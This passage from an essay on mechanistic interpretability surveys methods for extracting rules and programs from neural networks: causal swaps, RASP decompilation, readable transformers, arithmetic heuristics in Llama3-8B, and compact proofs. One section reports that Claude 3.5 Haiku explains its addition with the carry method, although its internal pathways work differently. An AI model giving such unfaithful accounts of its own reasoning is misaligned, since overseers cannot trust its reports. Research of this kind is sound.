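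Sutter and colleagues also tried flexible maps on untrained networks, whose weights were random. On the task with two pairs, using lists of numbers instead of shapes, more than 80% of swaps came out right. They then tested language models on sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed rule first checks the order in which the names appear, then picks a name. With a flexible map, 100% of these swaps came out right in language models with random weights, although those models couldn't do the task.

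Flexible maps also hid differences between layers that linear maps had revealed. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests where the network combines the two checks. With flexible maps, the swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. These came to do well on the language task only as the model learned it, which is how a useful test should behave. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction formally. A linear test will miss any result that a network stores in a way no linear map can pick out.

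We don't know how often this happens. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a step of this kind that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way. Researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, so their failure to find other examples is only weak evidence that none exist.

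Two precautions help, whichever maps a researcher uses. She can run the same search on an untrained network and disregard any rule that also passes there. She can also test the map on cases unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, most of its success disappeared.

### Turning a network into a program

A swap tests a rule that someone has already thought of. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start from the weights and look for a program. RASP is a small programming language with an instruction for each kind of operation in a transformer. Attention brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and other parts of the transformer then process each position separately.

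The method has two stages:

1. It rewrites the whole network as a program. If the network still works when a simple linear step replaces its normalisation (a step that rescales the activity in each layer), this can be done almost exactly. But the program is usually enormous. One network with four layers became 16,201,616 lines.
2. It removes every line it can without changing the answers much, and tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "find the same symbol". Huang and colleagues count the result as a success if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

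The 16-million-line program came from a network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. After the second stage, the program had three lines, which count how often each symbol occurs and output the one with the highest count. The program from a single-layer network started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent to the three-line one.

Another program copies a list of numbers in which none occurs twice, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. At each position, the program records which number came just before. After writing 14 and 23, it finds the position that 23 came just before and writes the number there, which is 6. Reading the program shows that it would have trouble if 23 occurred twice, because two positions would match. We could also learn this from its answers, but only if we thought of trying lists with repeats.

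Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to recover programs only from networks that could handle the longer inputs, because a short program for copying works on inputs of any length.

| Kind of task | Best network handles longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, copying, counting and similar | 8 tasks | 8 |
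| | 3 tasks | 0 |
| Recognising strings that follow a pattern | 14 patterns | 9 |
| | 3 patterns | 0 |

The connection is strong but not perfect. For five of the 14 patterns, the method couldn't get past the first stage because the network needed its original normalisation. Those networks may still contain short programs of another kind. The connection also sometimes failed in the other direction. When the researchers trained ten networks on one of the counting tasks, with different random starting weights, they recovered programs from two, although none of the ten could handle the longest inputs.

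The programs also didn't depend on one particular network. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol gave the same program, even though their surviving connections had seven different layouts.

Six networks were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer inputs. The researchers searched again for programs that matched these networks, requiring agreement only at the shorter lengths, and found them for three of the six. Nearly all the answers of the other three also fit a very short rule at those lengths, such as "copy the list", but nobody has found anything inside those networks that corresponds to the rule.

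Some of the recovered programs are also less readable than the examples suggest. The method replaced only about a third of the attention tables, and 19% of the operations that process each position separately, with simple named operations. A person had to study the rest as charts and state the rule themselves, which was usually possible because the charts' rows and columns stand for symbols and positions.

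### Building a network that can be read

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, made extraction easier by changing the network before training. In their Discrete Transformer, every inner value is a separate number. Each attention unit must end up copying a single earlier number, and each calculating unit usually receives only two numbers. Training starts with loose choices and gradually makes them definite.

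Once training ends, a program checks whether each attention unit always looks back a fixed distance or always picks the largest or smallest recent number. PySR, the formula search that the orbit studies used, then finds a formula for each calculating unit. One network learned whether exactly one of the last two binary digits, *x* and *y*, is a 1. Its formulas simplify to

*x* + *y* − 2*xy*

which gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for different digits and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two 1s. Jonathan Dancy's drug example has the same pattern, which no weighted sum of the features can produce. The term *xy* solves the problem because it lets each digit reverse the effect of the other.

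The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on division by three and 2% on a simulation of magnetism.

Zhang and colleagues could also change which program a network learned. A normal version found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic. A version without the calculating units learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it. Both versions follow the rule "give the larger number", but they carry it out differently.

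We can learn little about ordinary transformers from these results, because the design restricts the network to a few simple steps. The results do show that training can find a readable program when the design allows little else.

### Networks written by a language model

It is easier to test whether a method can read a rule from a network if we know the network contains one. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied networks whose weights OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written directly, without training. Astra read the code of a simple video game, then wrote the weights as text in a single reply. For the game Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, one of these networks had 20,486 weights, and Astra set all but 815 to zero.

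Goworek and colleagues gave the network's weights to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate copy of Astra, and asked each to translate the network into ordinary code. The models had the rules of the game but couldn't run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models also agreed on how the network works. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network doesn't use the bricks that the player is supposed to hit.

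The same two models also translated much worse networks, including one that scored 1 point where Astra's scored about 500. The models' programs matched those networks' moves too, including the mistakes, so readability doesn't depend on whether the rule is good.

| | Written by Astra | Trained by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights that are not zero | 4% | nearly all |
| Typical size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
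| Largest weight | 1,000 | under 9 |

Large weights make units switch fully on or off, like the conditions in a program. In a trained network, many small weights contribute to each result, so a reader can't ignore most of them. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights. Astra worked out where objects appear on the board but mostly missed how the games work.

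A network with many small weights can still have a short program. Huang and colleagues recovered programs from networks they had trained in the usual way. The written networks show only that these readers can find a program that is easy to see. If the readers fail on a trained network, the network may have no short program, or one that is hard to see.

Astra's written networks recognised only 50% of handwritten digits, while a trained network of the same design recognised 97%. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit got 82% right. Astra presumably has a good deal of information about what digits look like, but it couldn't turn that into accurate weights without seeing the images. This fits the idea that recognising digits takes many small pieces of evidence that are hard to state, though another writer might do better.

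### Many partial rules

The networks from which researchers extracted short programs were small, and each had learned only one task. Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and their results look different. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four older models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68.

They first located the parts that matter by swapping activity between problems. A few attention units copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, and units in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 units in each of 16 layers were enough for each of the four operations.

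Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Other units respond when the first number is even, or when it falls in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rough rules, each useful only some of the time, a "bag of heuristics".

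Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one unit supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports answers ending in 8, and a third supports answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also satisfies the third. It therefore gets the most support, although no unit has subtracted anything.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important units into types of heuristic. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit that heuristic, and by less on other problems. The units therefore affect the answers in roughly the way their patterns suggest. But a unit counted as an example of a heuristic if it matched the heuristic on just over 60% of the relevant problems, so many of the descriptions are loose. The researchers also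 chose the types themselves, and say this may have imposed human ideas on the model.

The way the models tokenize numbers may also have made them less likely to learn the school method. Llama3-8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the digits separately. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to column subtraction.

### Adding one way and describing another

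In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a tidier arrangement when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer. Another computes its last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two to get 95.

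When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That rule is correct and would predict every right answer the model gives, but it doesn't match the pathways the researchers found. The model presumably learned the description from explanations of addition in its training data.

The model's actual method can also be stated in a sentence: "estimate the sum, then choose the nearest number with the right last digit". If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct. The method works whenever the estimate is within four of the true sum. An estimate of 89, which is six too low, would give 85.

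The two rules therefore predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. Someone with a poor estimate also gets an answer that is wrong by ten, but this should happen when the estimate is far off, whether or not the sum involves a carry. A tester could look for this difference in a model's wrong answers without examining its internals, but would need harder sums to find enough mistakes as models improve.

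### Does a list of heuristics count as a stateable generalisation?

Each heuristic in Llama3-8B is stateable. For example, "favour answers from 150 to 180 when the true answer is in that range" is short and clear, and it covers many cases. The open question is whether the heuristics together make a usable rule.

A list of the 3,200 units for subtraction, with one 60-character line for each, would fill 64 pages. A table of answers would be much longer, since there are 501,501 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 1,000 and no negative answers, so the network has not simply stored each answer. But nobody could work out an answer by hand from 64 pages of overlapping rules, especially since they would also need to know how strongly each unit favours each number.

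Where the model is usually right, "it subtracts correctly" is shorter than the list of heuristics and predicts the model's answers better than the list could, so for most purposes there is little reason to use the list. It would be worth having if it predicted the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations for the mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more heuristics than the others, so the mistakes didn't come from having too few. The heuristics' combined support for the correct answer was lower on those problems, but only slightly on average, so the list has so far mainly explained successes that the shorter rule already predicts.

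It might be possible to shorten the list. The account of Claude's addition is short because it groups many units into two pathways, one for size and one for the last digit. If a similar summary of Llama3-8B's units predicted which subtractions the model gets wrong, the summary would be a stateable generalisation, even though thousands of units carry it out. If it predicted only that the model sometimes makes mistakes, it would describe the kind of mechanism without giving a rule for the model's answers. The holes that appeared when researchers removed a square of sums from training suggest that the summary should include how many similar problems the model has seen.

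### Measuring an explanation by the proof it shortens

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two studies of networks trained on the same task that gave seemingly sound but mutually inconsistent accounts of how the networks work. To choose between explanations, they suggest scoring each one by how well it fits minus its complexity, and preferring one whose score can't be improved by small changes. Adding an exception then raises the score only if it improves the fit by more than it lengthens the explanation, which penalises rescuing a rule by copying lines from the table.

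They also find compact proofs promising. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed this idea with 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. We can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, which takes a lot of computing but no understanding of how the network works. If we do understand how it works, we should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less computing.

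In these networks, attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and the network then copies whatever has the most weight. Even in the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the single 50 gets about 53% of the weight.

Among other things, this lets the proof skip some inputs. The network takes a weighted average of the numbers, so some inputs lie between others. If it gives the right answer for 50, 31, 31, 20 and for 50, 7, 7, 20, along with a few similar lists, it must also give the right answer for 50, 31, 7, 20. The results below are averages over the 151 networks.

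| Proof | Calculations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Skip inputs that lie between others | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one method of limiting errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third reduces the calculations much less, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. A low guarantee can therefore show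 that an explanation is incomplete even if it sounds convincing.

A compact proof is useful because it lets us measure how well we understand a network by two numbers, the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. Estimating accuracy alone would take only a few hundred random questions.

### Errors without a pattern

The simple account of attention leaves small errors in several parts of the network. These errors mostly cancel out, so they hardly matter in practice. But a proof has to show that they cancel, and there may be no short way to do that.

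Suppose an explanation leaves 10,000 errors, each of which changes a total by +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total error will typically be about 100. If we know only the size of each error, we have to allow for a total error of 10,000. We could check all the signs, but then the proof would be long again.

Gross and colleagues had a similar problem when they simplified each of the tables of weights that together determine attention. The worst-case error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They suspect that many networks have no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Larger networks have more layers across which errors could build up.

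This matters less for someone who wants a rule that is usually right. "The network outputs the largest number" predicts these networks well, and random testing can confirm its accuracy to within a fraction of a percent. Patternless errors prevent a short proof that the mechanism always produces those answers, but a short rule can still fit nearly all of them.

### Do networks contain explanations?

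*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that there are general reasons to expect a readable mechanism inside a trained network. A network can do well on new cases only if it has picked up some regularity in its training data. A regularity makes data compressible, so the network must have developed an internal structure that uses it. The steps by which that structure turns an input into an answer are the network's implicit explanation of that answer, and researchers can try to extract it.

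Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. By this standard, an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every answer. For example, the school method of addition gives the right sums, but its steps don't match the ones Claude 3.5 Haiku uses.

They accept that some of what a network contains may be memorised answers or faulty heuristics. They also recognise that people might be unable to understand a network's implicit explanation, so they add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They say the attempt to explain networks by their mechanisms can't succeed unless this conjecture is true.

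The argument depends mostly on the conjecture, because any network that does well on new cases has compressed something, but its weights may be the shortest description of what it has learned. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's argument about moral concepts also doesn't show that a pattern someone has learned can be written down as a rule. The best evidence for the conjecture is that researchers recovered a short program from most of the small transformers that handled longer inputs. The subtraction units in Llama3-8B are evidence against more ambitious versions of the conjecture. That model generalises to many problems, and researchers can describe most of its important units, but no short account of how those units combine predicts its mistakes.

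Much larger models may not reduce to a short program. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would, because its training data are so varied, but they suggest that it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

This doesn't refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi, since a mechanism can be understandable in principle and still take too long to work out. But for now, someone who wants to know whether a leading language model follows a particular rule can't expect to find out by working out its whole mechanism. She would have to find the part that handles one task, propose a rule for it, and test that rule on new cases or by swapping activity.
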